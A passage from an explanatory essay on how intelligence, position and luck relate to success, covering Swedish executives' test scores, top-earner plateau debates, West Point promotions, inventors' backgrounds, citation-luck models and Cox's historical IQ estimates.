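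The most successful group consisted of 148 men who ran companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion. The median man in this group scored higher than 83% of the population in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92% in noncognitive ability and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

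The table compares them with other groups. Both scores range from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Group | Cognitive score | Noncognitive score | Average income (kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.2 | 5.1 | 400,000 |
| Heads of small companies | 6.0 | 6.1 | 752,000 |
| Heads of large companies | 7.2 | 7.4 | 6,219,000 |
| Doctors | 7.5 | 6.4 | 834,000 |
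| Engineers | 7.1 | 5.9 | 572,000 |
| Lawyers | 6.7 | 6.1 | 761,000 |
| Finance professionals | 6.3 | 6.2 | 1,071,000 |

Doctors had higher cognitive scores than the heads of large companies, who stood out mainly for noncognitive ability. Adams and colleagues estimated how well each trait predicted becoming a chief executive, and gave noncognitive ability a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. A centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. When the three traits were combined using these weights, the median large-company chief executive scored higher than 95% of men.

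That leaves more than 60,000 men with a better combination of traits. Some had no interest in business, but about 18,000 worked in corporate management, more than 100 for every large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues therefore say a favourable mix of traits may be necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They suggest that experience, contacts and luck may decide who gets there, but they did not measure these.

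Founders would be a better test of inventiveness than hired managers, because a founder has to find a way into a market. Yet the heads of founder-run family firms had an average cognitive score of 5.8, against 6.3 for the heads of companies that no family controlled. Much of the gap reflected the size and industry of their firms. These founders also differ greatly from the ones who redefined the computer-game problem. Most ran small businesses, and opening an ordinary garage, for example, requires little invention.

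Adams and colleagues came closest to measuring strategy when they studied about 1,700 chief executives who had moved between companies. They looked for policies that each executive carried from one company to the next, such as how much the company borrowed or how many other firms it bought. More intelligent executives borrowed slightly more and made slightly more acquisitions, but the three traits explained almost none of the differences in style. These policies don't measure inventiveness, though, since a company can buy a competitor without doing anything its other competitors hadn't considered.

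### How intelligence changes the odds

Executives' cognitive scores show how intelligent people at the top are. Judging whether intelligence helps people get there requires knowing the chance that someone with a given score will reach the top. These two measures can give very different impressions.

Adams and colleagues list the share of all men, and of executives, in each of the nine cognitive bands. Dividing the executives' share by the share of all men gives the relative chance of becoming an executive at each level of ability. The IQ ranges are approximate.

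| Cognitive band | Approximate IQ | Share of all men | Heads of large companies | Chance of heading a large company, per 100,000 men | Chance of heading a small company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Below 89 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 89 to 96 | 15% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 96 to 104 | 22% | 11 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 104 to 111 | 17% | 34 | 16 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 111 to 119 | 13% | 45 | 27 | 2.6% |
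| 8 | 119 to 126 | 8% | 32 | 32 | 2.9% |
| 9 | Above 126 | 4% | 25 | 47 | 2.7% |

A man in the top band was about 12 times as likely to head a large company as a man in the middle band, although his chance was only about 1 in 2,100. Of the 148 heads of large companies, 25 came from the top band, fewer than from any of the three bands below it, but those bands contain many more men.

The last step up, from 32 to 47 per 100,000, is based on so few men that it could be due to chance. But the rate for heading a company with assets of 1 to 10 billion kronor, which is based on 672 men, also rises across the top three bands, from 114 to 140 to 167 per 100,000. The chance of heading a small company, however, levels off at an IQ of about 120. This may have more to do with career choice than with ability, since many very able men had other options. The top band contained about 7,600 engineers and 2,600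 doctors, but only about 1,900 chief executives of companies of any size.

IQs of 127 and 160 both fall in the top band, so the table can't show whether intelligence keeps helping within it. For executives' pay, Adams and colleagues divided the band into four groups, each containing about 1% of all men. Pay rose almost linearly with cognitive ability, with no sign that very high intelligence was a handicap.

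### A worked example

A simple model shows how leaders can be only moderately intelligent even though intelligence keeps helping. Suppose that success and IQ both follow bell curves and are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.3.

The most successful 1 in 10,000 people are all at least 3.72 standard deviations above average in success, and they average 3.96. Multiplying 3.96 by the 0.3 correlation between success and IQ gives 1.19 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, so their average IQ is about 118.

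A person with an IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average. The best guess for their success is 0.3 times 4, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. To reach the top group they need another 2.52, which must come from everything else that affects success, such as personality, contacts and luck. These other factors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954, so the person must be at least 2.64 standard deviations above average in them, which is true of about 1 person in 240.

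A person with an IQ of 100 has to make up the full 3.72, so they must be 3.90 standard deviations above average in everything else. About 1 person in 21,000 is that far above average. The person with an IQ of 160 is therefore about 85 times as likely to reach the top group.

In a country of 10 million people, the top group would have 1,000 members. About 320 people would have IQs of 160 or more, and only one or two of them would be in the group. More than 100 of the group's members would have below-average IQs, because 5 million people in the country do. Someone who met all 1,000 members would find very few geniuses and many ordinary people, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that genius doesn't help.

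The Swedish executives fit this model fairly well. About 1 in 8,600 of the men in the data headed a large company, and these executives had an average IQ of about 116. A correlation of about 0.28 would produce that average. It would also make men in the top band about 12 times as likely as men in the middle band to head a large company, which matches the real data.

The model fits less well at the extremes. It predicts that about 38 of the 148 executives would be in the top band, but only 25 were, and that nine would be in the bottom four bands, but only one was. Companies apparently require at least average intelligence for these jobs, perhaps because they usually want a degree, which 86% of the executives had. Above that level, the chance of heading a large company seems to rise a little more slowly than a straight line would.

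The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. The first row of the table keeps the same correlation, and each later row changes one assumption. In the second row, success rises with IQ as before, but only up to an IQ of 120. In the third, half the places in the top group go to people drawn at random from the whole population.

| Assumption | Average IQ of the top 1 in 10,000 | Chance at IQ 160 compared with IQ 100 | Chance at IQ 160 compared with IQ 120 |
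|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 118 | 85 times | 16 times |
| No further gain above IQ 120 | 113 | 5 times | The same |
| Half the places go by lottery | 109 | 34 times | 14 times |

The average IQ is lowest in the lottery row, even though a person with an IQ of 160 is still 14 times as likely to succeed as one with an IQ of 120. When intelligence does stop helping, the average is higher, at 113. So the average IQ of successful people can't, by itself, show whether there is a plateau. To find one, researchers have to compare success rates at different levels of ability, as the table of Swedish men does.

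### The dispute over top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay and military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men and seemed to find a plateau. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at about one standard deviation above the population average, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

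These figures give the average ability of people at each level of pay, so they don't show that extra intelligence stopped raising pay. The flat stretch still needs an explanation, because average ability would keep rising with pay if the two were linearly related and both followed bell curves.

Early luck that makes later success more likely could explain why cognitive ability plateaus among top earners. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which people with different levels of skill go through repeated trials. If past success doesn't affect later trials, the people with the most successes are also the most skilled. If each success makes the next more likely, people of moderate skill who start with a lucky run can overtake the most skilled. Luck can't improve the most skilled people's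 results much, because they would have succeeded in most of their trials anyway. People of moderate skill are also far more numerous, so they dominate the very top. Average skill is then highest among people who are very successful but not the most successful, even though skill helps everybody.

The economist Marko Terviö found no plateau in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), he analysed Finnish men's military test scores and their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average cognitive rank at about the 60th percentile. The average rank was 68 at the 90th percentile of earnings and 80 among the top 1% of earners, so ability rose faster near the top.

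Terviö also made the reverse comparison, looking at average earnings at each level of cognitive ability. Earnings rose with ability throughout the range, in an almost straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile and somewhat more steeply above that. This is stronger evidence against a plateau, because it compares the earnings of men with different scores.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later extended the work to Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country. Cowen (2024), in *IQ matters more at the very top*, quotes their finding that the relation was steepest among the highest earners in both countries. Men with the lowest cognitive scores were almost absent from that group, though some men with high scores earned very little. The top 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. The top 1% therefore seem about equally intelligent in both countries,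 and the main difference seems to be whether the men just below them are as intelligent as the top 1%.

Terviö could not explain the difference between Finland and Sweden. He suggested that the countries might separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that future high earners in Sweden might have tried less hard on the test. The Finnish records also replace wages in the top 1% with the median for that group. This would normally make the relation look flatter, so it doesn't explain the steepening, but it hides any decline within that group.

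High pay is also an imperfect sign of ability. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found no evidence that talent in Swedish finance had improved, on average or at the top, during decades when the industry's pay rose enormously. If a sector can pay far more for the same talent, some people will reach the top 1% because of where they work. That would weaken the link between pay and intelligence without making intelligence less useful for strategy.

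### Politicians

Politicians compete for a fixed number of seats, so one person's win is more clearly another's loss than with pay. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched Swedish election records since 1982 to the same kind of military scores, which exist only for men.

Candidates who lost local elections scored slightly above the population average in cognitive ability, and those who won scored higher. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 110, and members of parliament were 0.84 above, or about 113. Leadership scores from a separate interview rose similarly. Mayors had the same cognitive and leadership scores as the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees, although the mayors earned much less.

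Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers to test whether privileged families explain both the politicians' high cognitive scores and their careers. The gap in scores between politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background accounts for only part of the politicians' advantage. Their parents also had incomes much like everyone else's.

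Political success clearly goes with intelligence, but the most intelligent groups in the data were not politicians. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists. These academics, some of whom study political strategy, had among the lowest leadership scores. Among politicians, those in more influential offices don't always score higher. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet members of parliament scored higher.

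Swedish parties also control much of this selection, because they rank their candidates before voters see the list. A politician can therefore rise by impressing party colleagues without outmanoeuvring an opponent.

### Army officers and promotion

Some organisations may even select against intelligence. Spain, Mohundro and Banks (2015), in *Intellectual Capital*, describe a study that followed the careers of 13 years of graduates of West Point, the US Army's academy, with college entrance exam scores as the measure of cognitive ability.

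Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had 29% lower odds of early promotion to major, 18% lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel, and 32% lower odds of selection to command a battalion. If 10% of officers with average scores became majors early, about 7% of those one standard deviation higher would. The promotion boards had no direct information about the officers' cognitive ability.

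Spain and colleagues offer four possible explanations. Very able officers may spend more time in graduate school and other assignments away from combat units, and so have fewer performance reports. Senior officers may mistake able officers' questions for disloyalty. Able officers may lose motivation when they sense that the army doesn't value ideas. Or they may be worse at junior jobs, which might reward obedience more than thought.

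The pattern may have another explanation, because the study compared officers with similar grades at West Point. If two cadets earn the same grades but one had much higher entrance scores, that one probably worked less hard. The army may therefore have passed over officers because they were less diligent, not because they were more intelligent. Spain and colleagues report that the pattern held among cadets with low, medium and high ratings for military performance, which they use as a sign of motivation. But dividing cadets into three broad groups can't completely remove differences in diligence.

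Selection for West Point may also distort the result, much as selection for the NBA hides the advantage of height, because cadets with modest entrance scores probably got in on other strengths. The study controlled for whether cadets were recruited athletes, but it could not control for every such strength. The study is good evidence that high scores did not bring West Point graduates faster promotion, but weaker evidence that the army penalises intelligence.

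Other evidence in the article suggests that the army's preferences could work against inventive officers. Students at the US Army War College, which trains senior officers, scored lower than the general population on openness to experience, the trait that predicted creative activity among the Austrian adults. Those selected for brigade command scored lower still. The commander of an elite special operations selection team said the team avoided candidates with high IQ scores because "they take too long to make a decision".

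Spain and colleagues think that cognitive ability almost certainly matters for generals' strategic work, even if it doesn't help a lieutenant run a rifle range, but they have no data on generals' performance to test this. If they are right, the army may be choosing its future strategists by how well they did jobs that required little strategy, and the officers most likely to surprise an enemy may leave or stop being promoted before they reach strategic jobs.

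## Position, resources and luck

A person's position, meaning their office, contacts, information and resources, limits whether they can try an inventive strategy, and luck affects whether it works. People often explain success by position, money and luck instead of intelligence, but these explanations partly overlap, because intelligence may also help a person win office, make money and get more chances to be lucky.

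### Where inventors grow up

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. To study family background, they followed children born between 1980 and 1984. By their early thirties, about 8 in 1,000 children of the richest 1% of parents had become inventors, ten times the rate among children of parents with below-median incomes.

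Early maths scores account for only 31% of the gap in invention rates between richer and less well-off children, according to the researchers' data on about 430,000 children in New York City schools. Of the children from the richest fifth of these families, 1.93 per 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the rest. If the less well-off children had had the same spread of maths scores as the richer children in third grade, at about age 8, their rate would have been 0.96 per 1,000. Among children in the top 5% for maths, those from richer families were more than twice as likely to become inventors.

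Scores in eighth grade account for 48% of the gap. Either poorer children fall behind during those five years, or tests at 13 measure ability better than tests at 8. Bell and colleagues favour the first explanation but say they can't exclude the second from the scores alone. (Only 452 of the New York children became inventors, so all these figures are fairly rough.)

There is better evidence that the people a child grows up around matter. Children of inventors were nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, which could reflect inherited talent. But they were also especially likely to patent in their father's exact field, out of 445 narrow fields. Nearly 1 in 1,000 did so, compared with fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 who patented in the most closely related field. It seems unlikely that a child would inherit a talent for amplifiers but not for antennas, so upbringing probably explains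 some of this pattern.

Neighbours have a similar effect. Among people who worked in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, where there are many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if local women did, but local men's inventions had no such effect. The researchers estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the child's chance of inventing by at least 17%, and perhaps by 50%.

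Strategy may depend in the same way on exposure, which comes partly from a person's family and home town, whatever their intelligence. A shop owner whose parents ran a milk round has seen customers pay in advance for regular deliveries, and may think of coffee subscriptions without being especially clever.

Some children from poor families who never become inventors would probably have been outstanding ones. If only marginal inventors were missing, the few who do come from poor families should be better than average, since they had to overcome more. But their patents receive about as many citations as those of inventors from rich families. At the colleges that produce the most inventors, though, students from poor and rich families go on to patent at similar rates. Ability may therefore make up for a poor start if it gets a child into such a college, although the poor students who get in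 may be unusual in other ways too.

### Educated parents

The conscripts' records showed that children of rich parents are more likely to invent in Finland too. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million Finns and found that much of this difference disappears among people whose parents had the same education.

Educated parents may pass on ability as well as opportunities. To separate the two, the researchers used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Finland opened several new universities during the period, in places that depended partly on haphazard political decisions. Some parents took a master's degree only because a university had opened nearby, so the researchers could use their children's patents to measure the effect of the degree itself.

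For these families, having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points. This effect is very large, since only 0.67% of the whole sample became inventors. It may not apply to other families, because people who were waiting for a university to open nearby probably had more to gain from one than most.

For about 420,000 of the sons, the researchers also had IQ scores from military service. Comparing sons with the same IQ reduced the estimate but did not eliminate it. In one version, it fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. Educated parents therefore seem to help in ways that don't depend on their sons' intelligence. When the analysis uses distance to a university, they also seem to help very intelligent sons no more than others. This casts some doubt on the earlier Finnish finding, made without such a method, that family income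 and IQ reinforce each other.

The parental effect also seems to have weakened after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s, which delayed splitting children into academic and vocational tracks from age 11 to 16. The estimates for each period are imprecise, but if the finding is right, governments can change how much a person's starting position matters. The link between ability and invention may then differ between countries for that reason alone.

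### Why resources are rarely cheap

A person who starts in a poor position could try to buy a better one. *Strategic Factor Markets* (Barney, 1986) explains why this is difficult. Firms have to buy the resources their strategies need, often in competition with rivals. If everybody knows what a resource will be worth, bidding raises its price to about that value, and the buyer gains nothing.

Barney argues that a buyer profits from a resource by having more accurate expectations than others or by being lucky. Suppose a small warehouse near a coffee shop is worth $50,000 as storage and $90,000 as a place to pack coffee subscriptions. If every roaster in town has thought of subscriptions, they will bid the price up to about $90,000. If only one has, she can buy the warehouse for about $50,000 and gain about $40,000. A roaster who buys it for storage and discovers the better use a year later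 gains the same amount by luck.

Using a resource has a cost even when a firm already owns it, because the firm could sell it instead. A roaster who already owns the warehouse could sell it for $90,000 once everybody knows its value, so using it costs him that much. His gain came earlier, when he bought it for less than it turned out to be worth. Barney therefore treats existing resources as another case in which expectations differed.

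Intelligence might improve expectations. Barney doubts that studying the market can give one firm an edge, since its rivals can study the same market, and he advises firms to study their own skills instead. His argument assumes that everyone draws equally good conclusions from the same information. That assumption seems too strong, because in the experimental markets described earlier, people who were good at both solving abstract problems and anticipating competitors made more money.

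Inventiveness offers a more direct way to get resources cheaply. *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity*, a response to Barney, defines a strategic opportunity as a case in which a resource's price doesn't reflect the value of its best use. Bidders won't pay for a use they haven't thought of, so someone who reframes a contest may be able to buy the necessary resources at the old price.

She still needs the first $50,000. A bank that sees the building only as storage will lend on that basis, and the more original her idea, the harder the bank may be to convince. People with savings or rich relatives can do without the loan.

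Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that firms can't buy certain critical resources and have to build them up over time, which is less efficient when hurried. One example is the trust that persuades customers to pay for three months of coffee in advance. A clever newcomer might earn this trust faster than a dull one, but probably can't earn ten years' worth in six months.

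### Luck in scientific careers

Luck is easiest to study in careers that leave a long record of separate attempts. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, under which each of a creator's works has about the same chance of success, so people with more successes are mainly those who produce more work. Under the strictest form of the rule, all scientists' papers have the same odds, so scientists can improve their chances of success only by writing more papers.

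Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations in the ten years after publication and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years, but only because of how many papers they write at each stage.

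The strict rule failed in another respect. If all papers had the same odds, a physicist's other papers would say little about how good the best one was. In fact, the most successful papers came from people whose other papers also did well. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

citations = Q × p

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is a random draw for each paper. Everybody's draws come from the same distribution, in which about half are below 2.5 and about 1 in 200 is above 30. The table shows two imaginary scientists with four papers each.

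| Paper | Ann's draw | Ann's citations (Q = 2) | Ben's draw | Ben's citations (Q = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 24 |

Ben does better on three papers out of four, but Ann has the most famous one because of one very lucky draw. Given the spread of draws the researchers estimated, a paper by someone like Ann would beat one by someone like Ben about 21% of the time.

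On the model's logarithmic scale, Q has a variance of 0.21 and p has a variance of 0.93, so Q accounts for about 18% of the differences between individual papers. Because luck averages out over several attempts, Q would account for about half of the differences between scientists' averages over five papers, and about four fifths over 20. Someone who judges a strategist by one famous victory is therefore mostly judging luck. A record of 20 contests would be much more informative, but few generals or founders have one that long.

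*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the model to careers outside science, with similar results. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied programmers who publish free software packages, measuring success by how many other packages came to depend on theirs, in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. A programmer's biggest success came at a nearly random point in their career, with a slight tendency to come early, and a stable personal factor accounted for about a quarter of the differences in impact.

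The timing isn't always random. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that it was random among scientists in general but not in the years around tenure. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to come close together, which a constant Q doesn't explain. A strategist who wins three times in five years may therefore be in a good period that won't last.

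### What Q measures

Q can't be assumed to measure talent, because the physicists did not take an intelligence test. Albert-László Barabási told Northeastern University's *New study* that Q combines ability, education and knowledge. His co-author Roberta Sinatra said "This is not a measure of the quality of a scientist", and that it might also reflect a scientist's institution, location or gender. The mathematics would be the same whether Q reflected a scientist's ability or these circumstances.

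*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers another possible explanation for why some people's papers consistently do well. Scientists copy about 80% of their citations from the reference lists of other papers, and an extended model of this copying could also produce that consistency. Ibrahim and Zaki call their own stable factor a positional advantage for similar reasons. They also couldn't settle how much of the consistency in a programmer's success is permanent and how much is momentum that fades. The permanent share was 18%, 35% or 100%, depending on which half of the sample they used and how they handled a gap in the data.

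The draw p includes luck and everything else that varies from one paper to the next, such as effort, collaborators and how well the scientist chose that particular problem. A lasting talent for choosing problems would improve all of a person's papers, so it would appear in Q. A stable trait such as intelligence therefore can't reliably supply what remains in p.

### Why the very top can be less skilled

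One possible explanation for the plateau among Swedish top earners is Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, in which moderately skilled people with early luck can overtake the most skilled. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now describes such a simulation, in which five million players played 50 rounds. Each player's skill was fixed, and so was the degree to which one of their results carried over to the next.

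Carry-over can matter more than skill in producing a perfect score. A skilled player who wins 80% of rounds, with no carry-over, will most likely win 40 out of 50 and has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of winning them all. A mediocre player who has a 50% chance of winning the first round, but a 95% chance of winning again after each win, has about a 4% chance of winning all 50. A score of 40 is therefore a good sign of skill, while a perfect score is mainly a sign that the player was in a field with strong carry-over.

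Skill still helps within such a field. If the skilled player moved there and had a 98% chance of winning after each win, their chance of a perfect score would be about 30%, seven times the mediocre player's. So the model is a reason not to copy the most successful strategists, but it doesn't imply that skill is useless in strategy.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related effect. When a process repeatedly eliminates poor performers, the survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall. Denrell and Liu show in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that a product with a higher market share may be worse than its rivals if customers care about popularity as well as quality.

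### A simulation of talent and luck

A better-known simulation seems to be stronger evidence for luck. In *Talent vs Luck*, Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) placed 1,000 simulated people at fixed points on a map and gave each 10 units of capital. Talent followed a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events then drifted across the map at random for 40 simulated years. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it reached, while a lucky event doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

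In a typical run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average, and ended with 2,560 units. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with 0.625 units.

This result follows from the model's rules, under which talent only raises the chance of using a lucky event, from 60% for an average person to 89% for the most talented. Talent can't bring a person more lucky events, prevent unlucky ones, or help anyone move to a better part of the map. Having an innovative idea also counts as a lucky event that reaches people regardless of talent, so the model can't show whether intelligent people have more such ideas.

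Talent matters a lot even under these rules. Turning 10 units into 2,560 takes eight more doublings than halvings. Among people who meet exactly eight lucky events and no unlucky ones, 39% of those with a talent of 0.89 would use all eight, compared with 2% of those with a talent of 0.61. The richest person is usually close to average because only about 6 people in 1,000 have a talent above 0.85, and probably none of them will have such a run of luck. Geniuses are rare among chief executives for the same reason, which is that there are so few of them to begin with.

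Who wins depends on the rules of the simulation. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulates a contest in rounds where both talent and luck affect who advances. The winner needs a lot of both. The final places go mainly to very talented people, and luck then separates them. This model seems closer to a strategic contest, in which opponents test each other directly, than one in which events drift across a map.

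### How much ability can supply

Those who credit intelligence can reply that ability brings position, resources and luck, and this is partly true. In Finland, more than half of very intelligent men's advantage in inventing was associated with the degrees they earned, and a degree is a form of position. Able people may also make more attempts. Among the physicists, the correlation between Q and the number of papers was about 0.34 on the model's scale.

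The extra attempts don't add much, however. A physicist whose Q is one standard deviation above average would typically write about 34 papers instead of 28, which raises the citations of the best one by around 8%, while the higher Q itself raises them by 58%. More attempts are also a poor substitute for a higher Q. Ann would have to write about 1,700 papers for her best to match Ben's typical best out of 50.

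The correlation between IQ and patents or high office already includes any effect that intelligence has through education, money, contacts and extra attempts, so the reply doesn't make intelligence more important than the earlier figures suggest. If the correlation is about 0.3, IQ accounts for about 9% of the variation, including its effects through those routes. The other 91% comes from personality, health, interests, family and chance.

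Ability doesn't determine a person's parents, childhood neighbours or individual strokes of luck, or the position they gain through early luck. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study of researchers who narrowly won or lost a grant. The two groups were presumably about equally able, but the winners later received more than twice as much further funding. Better selection wouldn't entirely prevent this. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026), in *Selecting the Best*, show mathematically that an organisation trying to find the abler of two people should favour the one who performs better early on, even when performance is mostly noise. The effects of early luck then last, even though the organisation is doing its best to reward ability.

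Money can also buy attempts directly. The expert founders described earlier asked how much they could afford to lose, an approach that leaves a founder able to try again after a failure. Suppose one person's ideas work 10% of the time and another's 20%. If the first can afford five attempts and the second only one, the first has a 41% chance of at least one success and the second has a 20% chance. The more able person would need three attempts to have the better chance, and her family's savings may determine whether she gets them.

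## Strategic innovators in history

Researchers estimate the intelligence of past strategists such as Napoleon, who never took an intelligence test, by scoring traits from biographical records. This method is part of historiometry, the statistical study of historical figures. Famous commanders score lower than famous philosophers, but the scores depend heavily on what biographers happened to record about a person's childhood. Individual campaigns show in more detail how strategic inventions arose and how soon opponents countered them.

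### Estimating IQs from biographies

The best-known estimates come from Catharine Cox, who made them as a doctoral student at Stanford. In *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, Cox (1926) started with famous people and estimated how they would have scored on intelligence tests as children. Research on gifted children usually worked in the opposite order, testing children and waiting to see who became famous.

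Cox took her subjects from the top of a list of 1,000 eminent people that the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had ranked by how much space reference works gave them. According to *Shifting the Spotlight* (Huenestein, 2025), she kept only people who had left adequate records and whose eminence was beyond question and came from achievement rather than chance. This gave her 301 people, 192 creators and 109 leaders. Only eight were women, which reflects who could hold a command or an office more than who was intelligent.

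IQ at that time meant mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a 5-year-old who could do what most 10-year-olds do had an IQ of 200. These scores run higher than modern ones and don't show how rare a person's ability is. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018), an excerpt from a book by Dean Keith Simonton, describes how Cox's supervisor, Lewis Terman, had already estimated the scientist Francis Galton's IQ this way. At 4, Galton wrote to his sister that he could read any English book, recite 52 lines of Latin poetry and do multiplication. Terman concluded that his IQ was close to 200. Cox compiled similar evidence for all 301 people. She, Terman and a colleague, Maud Merrill, then independently scored each person twice, once for childhood up to 16 and once for ages 17 to 26.

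Sparse records lower such estimates. A rater who knows nothing about someone's childhood has no reason to guess much above 100, and raises the estimate only as evidence of precocity appears. Suppose two people both had a true IQ of 150. If the rater has enough evidence to move 80% of the way from 100 to the true IQ for one person but only halfway for the other, the estimates are 140 and 125. For this reason, Cox thought her subjects' true IQs were well above her estimates, and she added a correction based on the reliability of the records.

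The correction could be large. *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* (Simonton, 2006) lists Cox's scores for the eight US presidents in her sample.

| President | Up to 16 | Up to 16, corrected | 17 to 26 | 17 to 26, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Quincy Adams | 165 | 170 | 165 | 175 |
| Thomas Jefferson | 145 | 160 | 150 | 160 |
| James Madison | 120 | 150 | 135 | 160 |
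| John Adams | 120 | 150 | 145 | 155 |
| Abraham Lincoln | 125 | 145 | 140 | 150 |
| Andrew Jackson | 110 | 120 | 130 | 145 |
| George Washington | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| Ulysses S. Grant | 110 | 115 | 125 | 130 |

Madison's childhood IQ score is 5 points below Washington's before the correction and 20 points above it afterward. Simonton also wonders whether the corrected scores are too high. A historical figure's IQ quoted to the nearest five points could therefore easily be off by 20 or 30 points.

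### Soldiers and philosophers

The three presidents at the bottom of the table all made their names as generals, and the same pattern holds across the whole sample. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (2020) lists Cox's fields from lowest to highest estimated IQ: soldiers, then artists and musicians, then religious leaders and statesmen, then writers and scientists, then philosophers. Generals and admirals were estimated at about 20 points below everybody else.

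Some of that gap probably comes from the method. A child who writes Latin verse leaves a written record, while a child who is good at judging terrain or getting other children to follow a plan usually leaves none. Simonton objects in Nautilus that many of Cox's estimates rested on specialised skills that are rare even among adults, so scores from different fields aren't comparable. A future philosopher's childhood achievements resemble the items on an IQ test much more closely than a future admiral's do.

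The gap may also be partly real. Even then, intelligence could still be useful in war, just as it could be in business despite the moderate scores of Swedish chief executives.

### Intelligence and fame

Among the 301 people, estimated IQ correlated at 0.25 with eminence, measured by space in reference works. At that correlation, someone one standard deviation above the group's average IQ would typically rank about 120th in eminence instead of about 150th. There were many exceptions. Napoleon ranked first with an estimated IQ of at most 145, while the Venetian historian Paolo Sarpi ranked 242nd with an estimate of up to 195.

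Researchers have disagreed about whether the correlation is real, and Simonton has taken both positions. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199* summarises his 1976 reanalysis, in which he attributed the correlation to uneven data and, above all, to a bias in the periods from which Cox's subjects came. Uneven data could easily produce such a correlation, because famous people attract more biographers, who find more childhood feats, and those feats raise the IQ estimate.

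Later work mostly supports a modest link between IQ and eminence. The educational psychologist Herbert Walberg and his colleagues found a correlation of about 0.33 in Cox's data. Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain*, again found that eminence rose with IQ, using health records that Cox had collected but never published for 282 of her subjects. They also found that people who had been physically sicklier when young had higher IQs. Illness may have kept some children indoors with books, or it may have given parents a reason to write about them, in which case the IQ scores partly measure parental attention.

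Any bias in Cox's scores carries over to studies that reuse them. *Childhood giftedness and adulthood genius* (2008) is a more independent test, because Simonton applied her approach to 291 eminent African Americans and used raters who did not know whom they were rating. His 2018 book treats the link as well replicated. A correlation of 0.25 to 0.33 is close to the one that fitted the patent data. But everyone in these samples was already famous, which weakens the correlation, while the uneven records strengthen it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

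Cox thought character mattered as much as intelligence. She and an assistant rated 100 of her subjects on 67 traits, and persistence stood out. She concluded that people with high intelligence and the greatest persistence achieve more than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence. The ratings are not very reliable, since the correlation between the two raters averaged only 0.53 and fell to 0.13 for one trait. They may also be biased, because biographers tend to describe stubbornness as persistence when the person succeeded.

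### Monarchs and presidents

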